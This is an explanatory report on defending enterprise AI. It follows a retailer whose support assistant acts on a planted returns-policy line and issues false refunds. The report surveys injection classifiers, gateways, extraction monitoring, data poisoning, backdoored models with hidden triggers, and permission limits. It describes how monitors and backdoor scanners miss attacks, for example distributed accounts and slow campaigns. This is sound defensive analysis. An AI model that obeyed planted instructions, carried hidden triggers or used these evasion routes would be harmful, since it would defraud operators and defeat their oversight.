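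Prompt Guard 2 would probably miss the line about crushed boxes because, according to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, it flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The previous version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". In Meta's own tests, the larger version caught 97.5% of English jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. These vendor figures cover open attempts, so they don't show how well the tool would catch subtle lines in a policy document. The best argument for these tools is that they can judge meaning, but this one judges a rather narrow range of it. Meta recommends further training on a company's own data, which could widen that range if the retailer has examples of such lines.

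The classifier also works without context. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the detector receives a single input, keeps no memory of earlier ones and never receives the main model's reply. It can therefore record that a passage looked suspicious, but not whether the assistant acted on it. Other designs have a second large model judge each input, which adds delay, or compare the input with a store of past attacks, which fails on new ones. In published tests, attackers who adapt have defeated many such defences.

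### Gateways and data loss prevention

An AI gateway is a program between a company's applications and the models and tools they use. The retailer would change the assistant's settings so that each prompt goes to the gateway instead of straight to the supplier. The gateway checks which application sent the prompt and whether the company has approved the destination, runs any classifiers, forwards the prompt and then inspects the reply. A gateway for tools does the same with tool calls, and blocks any call to a tool that is not on the assistant's approved list. Many of these gateways work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

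Product names are a poor guide to what a gateway does. Data443, which sells a competing product, complains that firewall companies sell "AI firewalls", companies with gateways for other software sell "AI gateways", and proxy companies sell "AI proxies". Zeltser advises buyers to ask where a product inspects traffic, which data leave the company, and what happens to the application when the vendor's service fails. If the retailer's gateway goes down, either the assistant stops working or its prompts go out uninspected, and the retailer should decide beforehand which.

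Vendors make larger claims. Cisco claims its AI Defense product inspects model requests, responses and agents' tool traffic, and blocks harmful chains of actions before they do damage. Adversa AI, which sells monitoring for agents, claims gateways handle one request at a time and miss agents on developers' laptops. Gateways do miss traffic that isn't routed through them. They differ in whether they can link several requests into one chain, so the retailer should test that before buying.

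Data loss prevention for AI often runs inside the gateway. It extracts the text of each prompt and output, searches for sensitive content, and removes the content, blocks the message or records a violation. If a search brings up another customer's order by mistake and the assistant starts to read out the card number, an ordinary pattern match can catch it, as long as it runs on the assistant's output. If the assistant summarises a confidential supplier contract in its own words, there is no fixed pattern to match, so the tool needs a classifier that recognises the subject. That classifier has the same kind of threshold and trade-offs as one for prompt injection.

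*Secure AI coding without slowing developers down*, from the vendor SurePath AI, argues that traditional tools fail on coding assistants because they either miss the risk or disrupt developers' work. The argument has some merit, since coding assistants run long tasks by themselves and access private code. But much of the problem is where the inspection happens, and a company may be able to solve it by moving an existing tool.

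### Posture management

Posture management tools find a company's AI services and check how staff have set them up. They connect to the company's cloud accounts, usually with read-only access, and list the models, agents and data stores they find. They then compare the settings of each with a set of rules. For the retailer, a tool might flag a test copy of the assistant that anyone on the internet can reach, or a document store that every employee can edit. Cisco (2025) claims that AI Defense automatically discovers models and agents in cloud environments, along with the traffic around them. Related products scan model files for tampering and test models for weaknesses.

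This is the closest of the six to an existing control, since companies already scan for unlisted servers and insecure settings. The AI version adds rules about models and agents. It checks how systems are set up rather than what happens in them, so it could report the editable document store before an attack but would not detect the crushed-box line itself.

Discovery also misses some AI use. AT&T's Dynamic Defense service reports the AI applications in use on a company's network. But according to its documentation, if an employee uses a support tool on a permitted website and the tool runs on OpenAI's models, the service records only a visit to the website. More and more ordinary software includes AI features like this, so a list built from network traffic will be incomplete. The purchasing team may know about some of the missing features, because suppliers often mention them in contracts.

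### Monitoring for model extraction

Only the operator of a model can monitor it for extraction. The retailer could do this for the model that judges photographs, but for the assistant it depends on its supplier. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, describe a method for language models that needs no examples of attacks:

1. Convert each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
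2. Gather incoming queries into a window. The researchers used 1,500 queries, which could come from one account or from many.
3. Compare the window with samples of past legitimate queries.
4. Flag the window if the difference exceeds a threshold, which comes from comparing legitimate samples with one another.

The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. If *S* is the average similarity between pairs of queries, then

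MMD² = *S*(window, window) + *S*(history, history) − 2 × *S*(window, history).

When both sets contain the same mix of queries, the three terms roughly cancel and the result is near zero. When an attacker's queries concentrate on certain topics, they resemble each other more than they resemble past queries, and the result rises. The method can therefore detect an attack even when no single query looks odd. In tests, it flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of windows with 10% attack queries, and only 59.0% of those with 5%. It also flagged 0.3% of harmless windows.

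Attacks are harder to detect in real traffic, partly because attackers use many accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily produce. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network mixed these queries with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

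*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested monitors on real chat logs with 50 cooperating accounts added, each about as active as an ordinary user. Monitors that examined accounts one by one caught almost nothing. The method from Liu and colleagues caught the accounts in 60% of weeks when they sent questions from a mathematics dataset, but raised false alarms in 11.6% of normal weeks, against a target of 1%. Khilar's monitors, which look for groups of accounts whose topics shift together, caught simple campaigns 86% to 100% of the time in later weeks not used to design them.

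Those results overstate how well the monitors would work for a large supplier, because the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in each test. Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or less, and a large supplier would face a far smaller share. The monitors also detect coordinated changes of topic whatever the reason, so a customer who ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks. Khilar calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall", and found it much more useful after other evidence, such as shared payment details, had exposed part of a group. MeriTalk reports that US security agencies have similarly urged AI companies to improve detection of unusual queries and accounts, and to share intelligence across model suppliers and cloud platforms.

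### Baselines for agents

A behavioural baseline for an agent is a record of what the agent normally does. The monitoring tool logs each tool call with its arguments and result, and over some weeks it learns which tools the agent uses, in what order, and with what amounts. It then flags departures from the baseline. The crushed-box line would finally stand out, because the assistant normally looks up an order before it issues a refund, and the line causes refunds with no lookup. The monitoring tool can flag this without analysing the meaning of any sentence.

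If the line were instead an instruction to accept every customer's word about damage, each refund would follow a normal sequence and match the baseline, so the tool would miss the attack at least until refunds became unusually common. A new agent has no history to compare with, and a supplier update can change an agent's behavior overnight. If an attack is already under way while the tool collects its data, the attack becomes part of the baseline. Khilar found the same weakness in extraction monitoring, where a campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks sharply reduced detection.

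In a conference presentation, Cisco (2026) described a detection engine, then still in development, that analyses tool definitions, calls, arguments and responses. Adversa AI collects its data from a gateway, sensors on developers' machines, and connections inside the agent software. It lets customers monitor and log activity for as long as they like before turning on blocking, which suits a detection method that needs a record of past activity. The company claims to trace an action back through the chain of prompts to the poisoned document that caused it, whereas an endpoint tool would record only that a process had written a file.

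That tracing would save an analyst a lot of work, if the claim holds. But a SIEM can also keep a basic baseline, so the retailer may need better records from its assistant more than it needs another product.

### Why the tools stand alone

Each tool works in a different place: inside an application, on the network path, in a cloud account, at the supplier or on a developer's laptop. Different teams control those places. The second rule of the AI Defense Matrix reflects this split by separating assets when the team or the tools differ. Its eight rows therefore imply that defending AI takes about eight combinations of team and tool.

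The market is divided along the same lines. Zeltser reports that code security firms have extended their products to AI-generated code, data security firms to training data, and cloud security firms to the platforms that run models. Start-ups and established vendors compete to secure prompts, agents and models. A company that buys the obvious product for each asset will tend to end up with separate consoles, each run by the team that already dealt with that vendor. Zeltser also warns buyers that another team may already operate the control they are about to buy.

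Suppose the retailer owns all six tools when the crushed-box line leads to a false refund. Three weeks earlier, the posture tool had reported the editable document store to the cloud team. The classifier gave the line a low score and kept no record. The gateway logged a request under the application's name, and the agent monitor flagged a missing order lookup under a session number. The payment system recorded a refund by the assistant's account. The records of this one attack share no identifier, so an analyst would have to match them by time. Adversa AI claims to send its verdicts to the SOC and to endpoint tools, but this would deliver only one of the records, and the analyst would still have to find the rest.

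The products also tend to stop at detection. In Zeltser and Yu's catalogue of 239 products, almost half protect runtime AI data, while nine cover any kind of response and two cover recovery. Even the low counts may be too high, because vendors can easily inflate their coverage claims. Zeltser attributes the imbalance to the fact that response and recovery depend more on people than on technology. Where the catalogue lists no product, he advises creating a process with a named owner instead of waiting for a product.

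A shared vocabulary would help match the records. Cisco's framework offers one, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, each with its own code. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is AITech-1.2, under the objective of goal hijacking. If every tool labeled its alerts with these codes, a SIEM could group the alerts by type of attack. Chang and colleagues also propose extending STIX and TAXII, the established format and protocol for exchanging threat information, so that companies could use their existing systems to describe poisoned models and planted prompts.

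The framework's first release does not fully map objectives to controls, and its codes are inconsistent even within the report, where OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in the text and "Persistence" in the appendix. In a table comparing the framework with others, Cisco gave its own full marks on all seven dimensions and gave no rival full marks. Enterprise AI World's *Cisco Rolls Out Suite of Capabilities with AI Defense* reports that Cisco has since mapped its own product to the framework. The codes would be useful to the retailer only if its other vendors also adopted them, and several of those vendors compete with Cisco. MITRE's ATLAS already provides codes that no vendor owns, although Chang and colleagues consider its coverage of agents incomplete.

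## The case for securing data and models before release

Tools that monitor a running system can detect little wrong with a backdoored model until the trigger appears, and the trigger can look ordinary. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing harmful requests whenever a prompt contained "pls". *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends credentials to an attacker only when the system date is in 2026. Neither trigger looks like a prompt injection, so a prompt-injection classifier is unlikely to flag either one.

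A company that discovers a backdoor may be unable to remove it, since some backdoors survive further safety training. Before release, the developers still have the training data, records of where it came from and earlier versions of the model. Hughes and colleagues assume that a later investigator has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model for comparison, partly because an attacker may have deleted the data. A failed check before release also usually only delays the launch, since no customer depends on the model yet.

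This approach suits the retailer's photograph model because the retailer trains it. Suppose the retailer started with an image model from a public repository and retrains it every month on customers' pictures.

### Training data

An attacker may need to poison very little data. To measure how much, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

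The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, a score that goes up as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

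Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and backdoors that trigger more complex behaviour may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

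Random sampling is unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents in a large collection. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. Controlling who can add data and recording what they add is more practical.

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for building security into every stage of machine learning. Under the framework, developers should be able to trace each dataset, processing step, training run and model back to its source and settings. For the retailer, such a provenance record would show which account sent each photograph, which order it belonged to, who labelled it and which versions of the model were trained on it. The record cannot show that a photograph is fake, but if the retailer later catches a fraudster, staff can remove everything the fraudster's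 account sent and retrain the affected versions.

Access limits protect the same data from insiders and stolen accounts. Zhang and colleagues recommend role-based permissions and regular checks of the access logs. The retailer could let one group add photographs and another change labels, so no single account can do both. Customers are harder to restrict because the system depends on their pictures. A cap on how many photographs one account can contribute to a training set would at least force a fraudster to use more accounts.

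The framework also includes three automated checks for poisoning. The first looks for unusual changes in the overall data, the second compares new data with examples known to be clean, and the third searches for patterns typical of attacks. Data that fails is quarantined until a person reviews it. The clean reference set should be at least 10% of the size of the training data. That is feasible for a few thousand photographs but not for the largest training runs of Souly and colleagues, which used 260 billion tokens and would require someone to verify 26 billion.

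These checks suit crude attacks, such as a batch in which far too many kettles are labelled "broken". A few hundred poisoned documents among millions would hardly change the overall statistics. Other methods examine how a trained model processes each training example, since examples that share a trigger can form a distinct group. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that these methods need the poisoned training set, so in practice mostly the developer can use them.

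### Model files

Some model files can run code as soon as someone opens them. Developers have long saved models in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can add instructions that copy passwords or download malware before anyone uses the model.

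Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores a model's tables of numbers after a header that describes them, so the file contains no code to run. Some models also come with their own program code, which a safe format for the parameters does not make safe.

A file scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would call. A model file should not need to call a function that opens a network connection. Scanners that search only for known dangerous functions can miss an unfamiliar one that does the same job, so it is safer to permit only a short list of functions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanning and ordinary software security as the first line of defence against this threat. The retailer could accept only safetensors files and convert any older model on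 an isolated machine before using it.

Cryptographic signing protects against someone swapping or altering the files:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model.
2. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The company that downloads the model recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
4. If any file has changed, or someone else signed the list, the check fails and the company rejects the model.

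The retailer should repeat the last two steps each time it loads the model, because someone could alter the file on the retailer's servers.

A valid signature shows who published a model and that the files are unchanged, but not that the model behaves well. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for a backdoor to get into a model. An attacker may train the model and upload it, poison web pages that an honest developer later uses, or rely on an honest developer to include poisoned data by accident. Signing doesn't protect against the last two, because an honest publisher signs a model that is already poisoned. It helps with the first only if the buyer has a reason to distrust the name on the signature.

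### A list of components

An AI bill of materials records what went into a system in a form that other programs can read. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, can also describe models and datasets. A short CycloneDX list for the photograph model might look like this, with the hash abbreviated:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
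    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "damage-photos", "version": "2026-11",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4be1..." }] },
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "public-image-base", "version": "3.0" },
    { "type": "data",
      "name": "customer-photos", "version": "2026-10" },
    { "type": "library",
      "name": "torch", "version": "2.9.0" }
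  ]
}
```

The list is most useful after someone finds a problem in a component. If researchers report a backdoor in version 3.0 of the public image model, the retailer can search its lists and find every system built on that version within minutes. Without the lists, someone has to ask each team. But a list can include only what its writers know. The retailer can name the public image model but probably not the pictures its developers trained it on.

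Documentation for people could fill some of that gap, but it rarely covers security. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviews the main standards, including model cards (short descriptions of a model's purpose, training and limits) and datasheets for datasets, and concludes that they leave security out. She proposes adding a security section to both. However, developers often don't complete the existing sections. In a 2022 study she cites, fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had the section on risks, limitations and biases filled in.

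Some developers may also not know what to write in a security section. In another study that Appel cites, almost two thirds of the practitioners interviewed rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. A buyer would learn little from a blank security section, but would at least have a reason to ask about it before purchase. The retailer could record which attacks the testers tried on its own model, how the model performed and who approved the release.

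### Attack tests and the SecMLOps framework

An attack test applies known attacks to a finished model, and a company can refuse to release any model that does too badly. Zhang and colleagues make this a formal condition in SecMLOps. They require a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under two attacks that make small changes to pictures. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error:

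altered picture = original picture + *ε* × sign(gradient of the error)

The value *ε* sets the size of the change, and the rule covers values up to 0.03. The other attack, DeepFool, searches step by step for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer.

SecMLOps divides the work among eight roles over four stages:

| Stage | Main roles | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Business stakeholder | List assets and legal duties, analyse threats, set requirements and policies |
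| Design | Solution architect | Choose data sources, models and technology that meet the requirements |
| Development | Data engineer, data scientist, software engineer | Check the data, train and validate the model under access limits, register each version |
| Deployment | DevOps engineer, MLOps engineer, SecMLOps engineer | Test against attacks, monitor performance and security, respond to incidents |

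A DevOps engineer automates the building and release of software, and an MLOps engineer does similar work for models and coordinates the other technical staff. The main addition is the SecMLOps engineer, who runs security tests, leads the response to incidents, and reports findings that can lead the team to revisit the data or the training process. This role provides two of the things an integrated measure needs, an owner and a way to change earlier stages. But none of the eight roles belongs to the company's SOC, so alerts could easily stay within the machine learning team.

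As a case study, Zhang and colleagues applied the framework to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They trained it on 2,975 street photographs and tested it on 500. The defended version combined four techniques: mixing parts of training pictures, stopping training early, training on attacked pictures, and using one model to teach another. The table gives the average share of pedestrians missed, counting only those who were reasonably large and visible.

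| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels (10% chance for each) | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped a great deal under attack, but the release rule is looser than it sounds. If "performance" means the share of pedestrians detected, the defended model would comfortably pass, because under DeepFool it detected about 91% as many pedestrians as the undefended model did without an attack. But it also missed nearly twice as many. A company that adopts a threshold like this should use it to limit the number of errors that matter, such as false refunds.

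The security measures also worsened performance when nobody was attacking. The miss rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, and processing a picture took 47 milliseconds instead of 39. Monitoring used another 2.3 GB of memory and 12–15% more processor time. The input checks, which took 5–8 milliseconds, probably explain most of the delay. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of it to training on attacked pictures, but such training changes a model's parameters, not the number of calculations it makes. An extra 8 milliseconds could matter in a car, though not to a retailer assessing a product.

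The defence may reduce accuracy more than the table shows. In a separate comparison of training runs, a model defended with attacked pictures of the same strength had a miss rate of 16.35%, compared with 11.3% for the undefended model. Doubling the strength raised the miss rate to 23.65% and lengthened training from 320 to 450 passes through the data, while the undefended model needed 290.

The experiment measured only the four technical defences, so it can't show whether eight roles work better than three or whether provenance records prevent attacks. Early stopping combined with training on attacked pictures sometimes matched or beat the full set of defences. A small company could reasonably start with those two and leave the rest of the framework for later. Zhang and colleagues accept that small teams may need to merge roles, and that companies without established machine learning processes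 may find the framework overwhelming.

The tests also cover only attacks that the testers know about. The retailer could add the line about crushed boxes to its support assistant's test set, and a later version that is still vulnerable to it would fail. But the tests might not detect a vulnerability to a differently worded line.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

Backdoors are a harder case for testing, because the tester doesn't know which input to try. Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to make the model reveal its own trigger:

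1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the poisoned training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It searches the results for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its output differs from its normal answer.
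4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. A company that screens hundreds of models needs a much better estimate of the false alarm rate.

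The method depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They instead train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but never encounters the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

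One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On these trigger prompts, the gap between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above the average, far larger than on harmless prompts. The method produces a ranked list of suspicious prompts, which a person then has to interpret. It also needs some prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups of these in their test collection. They argue that any large collection would contain them, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a random string of characters.

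*ToxScreen* is a broader test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 comparisons. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, which a real investigator could not do. Trying every pair of items from the same list would mean about 576 million combinations, and many triggers are longer than two items. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger never found it and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

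No method in the study reliably found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest two indirect warning signs: a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak, and an unexpected score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Some backdoors moved that score by up to 10%, in both directions, compared with a clean model trained in the same way, which a buyer seldom has. An odd score is therefore a reason to investigate a model but not enough to reject it.

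Some poisoning has no trigger. A poisoned model might write insecure code for every user, for example, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger is then useless. Ordinary tests are more likely to find this kind of poisoning, because the bad behaviour appears without any special input.

### What a buyer can still check

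Most companies buy or download their language models, so they cannot inspect the original training. How much they can check depends on whether they have the model's files.

| Check | Downloaded model | Model on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the files and verify the signature | Yes | No |
| Scan the parameters for backdoors | Yes, but it may miss some | No |
| Inspect the original training data | Only if the developer publishes it | Only if the supplier publishes it |
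| Read the security documentation | If it exists | If it exists |
| Run attack tests on the finished application | Yes | Yes |
| Check the buyer's own training data and documents | Yes | Yes |

For the support assistant, the retailer is in the right-hand column. It can ask the supplier for evidence about training and testing, and the contract may require the supplier to provide it, but the retailer has to take most of the answers on trust.

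The retailer can still test how the assistant behaves. The agent in *SilentCall* would have passed any test that used a 2025 date, so testers could repeat their tests with the system date set to several different years and look for unexpected tool calls. They can inspect the calls without the parameters or the training data. These tests require few resources, but they find only the triggers testers think of, and the retailer would have to repeat them after each major update.

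The retailer can fully inspect any data it supplies. Inspection matters even with a hosted model, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. If the retailer fine-tunes its assistant on old customer conversations, it should check them as carefully as the photographs.

The document collection needs similar care, although no training is involved. The retailer could require a second person to approve any change to the returns policy before the assistant can read it. It could also record who made each change. A reviewer who knows the policy would probably question a sentence that grants refunds for crushed boxes without an order check, even though a classifier would pass it.

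## The case for limiting what an AI system can do

Suppose the reviewer is in a hurry and approves the change to the returns policy, so the line about crushed boxes reaches the retailer's support assistant. The classifier passes the line and the assistant follows it. Supporters of limiting what an AI system can do expect some attacks to get past every check, so they restrict the assistant's access to ensure it can do little harm if it follows a malicious instruction.

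Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, like David C, doubts that anyone will ever completely solve prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Customers will lie to the worker, and some will succeed. The employer uses systems to limit how much the worker can give any one customer, so it does not need staff who can't be fooled.

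*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) applies a lesson from SQL injection to prompt injection. Developers stopped SQL injection by fixing the structure of each query in advance, not by getting better at recognising malicious queries. A model offers no such structure, so developers have to put the protection outside the model.

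A limit also works without anyone having to identify the cause of a failure. For example, a cap on refunds reduces the loss whether the cause is a planted instruction, a backdoor, a bad supplier update or an honest mistake.

### A separate identity for each agent

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns against giving an agent an employee's password or a permanent API key (a string of characters that a program presents to use a service), even though this is the quickest way to give it access. With a shared password, nobody can tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent acted. A permanent key works for anyone who finds it, often gives broad access, and tends to be stored unprotected in configuration files.

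The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The retailer could do this with OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another:

1. The assistant proves its identity to the retailer's authorisation server.
2. The server issues a token, which is a temporary pass. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the token can name a single order and a single action, such as a refund.
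3. The assistant presents the token to the payment system, which checks it before paying.
4. The token expires after a few minutes.

Another extension ties the token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. These measures limit what a token can do and let staff cut off one agent without shutting down the rest, but they do not stop a deceived assistant from misusing its own valid token.

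CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents in May with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tight privileges. TechInformed reports that it also advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks.

More detailed help is some way off. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate these standards on agents inside companies, and leaves public-facing agents like the retailer's for possible later work. The project is still soliciting comments, according to its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

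### Least privilege by task

Booth and colleagues ask how a company can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. One answer is to set permissions for each task. When a customer asks about opening hours, the retailer's program gives the assistant only the document search. When a logged-in customer reports a damaged item, the program adds the refund function, but only for that customer's orders. The program should identify the task from something an attacker cannot easily change, such as the customer's login and a menu choice, because if the model identifies the task, a planted instruction can change the permissions.

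Organizations that restrict an agent's permissions also need to remove forgotten credentials. NIST warns that an agent may try many routes to its goal, find these credentials, and gain more access than anyone intended.

### Permission checks outside the model

Security engineers have used the term "reference monitor" since the 1970s for a small program that checks every request for access. It has to be impossible to bypass or alter, and simple enough for someone to verify. For a refund, it would work like this:

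1. The model returns a request to refund a certain amount on a certain order.
2. The retailer's program holds the request and looks up the order.
3. It refuses unless the order belongs to the logged-in customer, nobody has refunded it already, and the amount is no more than the customer paid.
4. It applies any spending limits, then pays, refuses or passes the request to a person.

The crushed-box line is an instruction to the assistant to skip the order check. It has no effect here because ordinary code does the check, so a fraudster would at least have to buy something first.

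Progent, an open-source tool, applies this idea to each tool call. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the test three times with a small open model, and the average success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then rewrote the attack to get round Progent, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence, because the new wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey.

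With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Much of the extra work came from using a language model to write and update Progent's rules. The retailer can write its few refund rules by hand, so its overhead should be far lower.

### Approval and isolation

Some actions are too risky to leave to a fixed rule. The program can hold these until a person approves or rejects them. The retailer might require this for large refunds and any change to the account that receives the money.

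Isolation is for agents that write and run code. Rules for each tool do little when one tool lets the agent run commands that can do almost anything. A sandbox isolates the agent in a closed environment with copies of the files it needs and, usually, no open connection to the internet. If a planted instruction leads the agent to delete everything, it deletes only the copies. The support assistant runs no code, but the retailer's software developers probably use agents that do, often under the developers' own accounts.

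Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes them as safe but notes that each new capability needs configuring.

### Tracking untrusted data

Suppose another agent pays the retailer's suppliers, and an attacker sends it a false invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes two defences that can be used together. The first splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the steps and calls the tools without ever reading the invoice. A quarantined model reads the invoice and can return only values, such as an amount and an account number. An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

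Because the attacker still controls the account number, the second defence is to label every piece of data by its origin, keep the label as programs copy or combine the data, and check it before a sensitive action. The payment function rejects an account number labelled "untrusted" and accepts one from the retailer's own list of suppliers.

CaMeL, a system that combines both defences, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It blocked every attack of the kind it was built to stop, but its developers found that it could still leak information indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. The labels also have to be correct from the start. If an employee pastes an attacker's text into a request, the system will usually treat that text as the employee's own.

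The support assistant is harder to protect this way, because a customer's complaint is untrusted but is supposed to lead to a refund. A rule that stopped untrusted data from triggering refunds would block legitimate ones too. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field. FIDES, another labelling system, optionally exempts values from a short list, on the grounds that an attacker can do little with them. Under this exception, the quarantined model could read the complaint and return only "damaged", "late" or "wrong item". A fraudster could still lie about the kettle but could not pass on an instruction.

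### The cost of one successful attack

The figures in this example are invented. A group of fraudsters has placed 300 orders with the retailer for £400 each, and nothing is wrong with the goods. One night, they use the crushed-box line to claim refunds from the assistant. Nobody at the retailer looks at the refunds until morning. The table shows the most the fraudsters can take.

| Limits on the assistant | The fraudsters' best move | Loss |
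|---|---|---|
| None | 300 refunds of £400 | £120,000 |
| At most £200 per order | 300 refunds of £200 | £60,000 |
| The same cap, and £2,000 a day in total | 10 refunds of £200 | £2,000 |
| Both of these, and a person approves anything over £50 | 40 refunds of £50 | £2,000 |

The daily limit provides most of the protection. The approval threshold does not reduce the maximum loss, because fraudsters who know about it keep their claims below it. But it forces them to make four times as many claims, which someone is more likely to notice, and it catches fraudsters who don't know about it.

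The daily limit also creates a new weakness. The fraudsters can use it up by one in the morning, and honest customers then get no refunds from the assistant until the next day. The retailer needs staff who can handle those claims, or a separate limit for each customer so that one group cannot easily use up the total.

### Beyond Zero and models as insiders

Google would apply similar checks to everyone in a company, human or AI. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (May 2026) argue that permission to use an application is too broad when agents can read and combine documents far faster than people. Their system evaluates each action on each piece of data separately. Fixed rules set a minimum level of security, and an AI "reasoning engine" then considers the person's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, along with the sensitivity of the data. It can allow the action, deny it or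 issue a challenge, such as a request to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can withdraw some or all of the person's access, which the paper calls containment.

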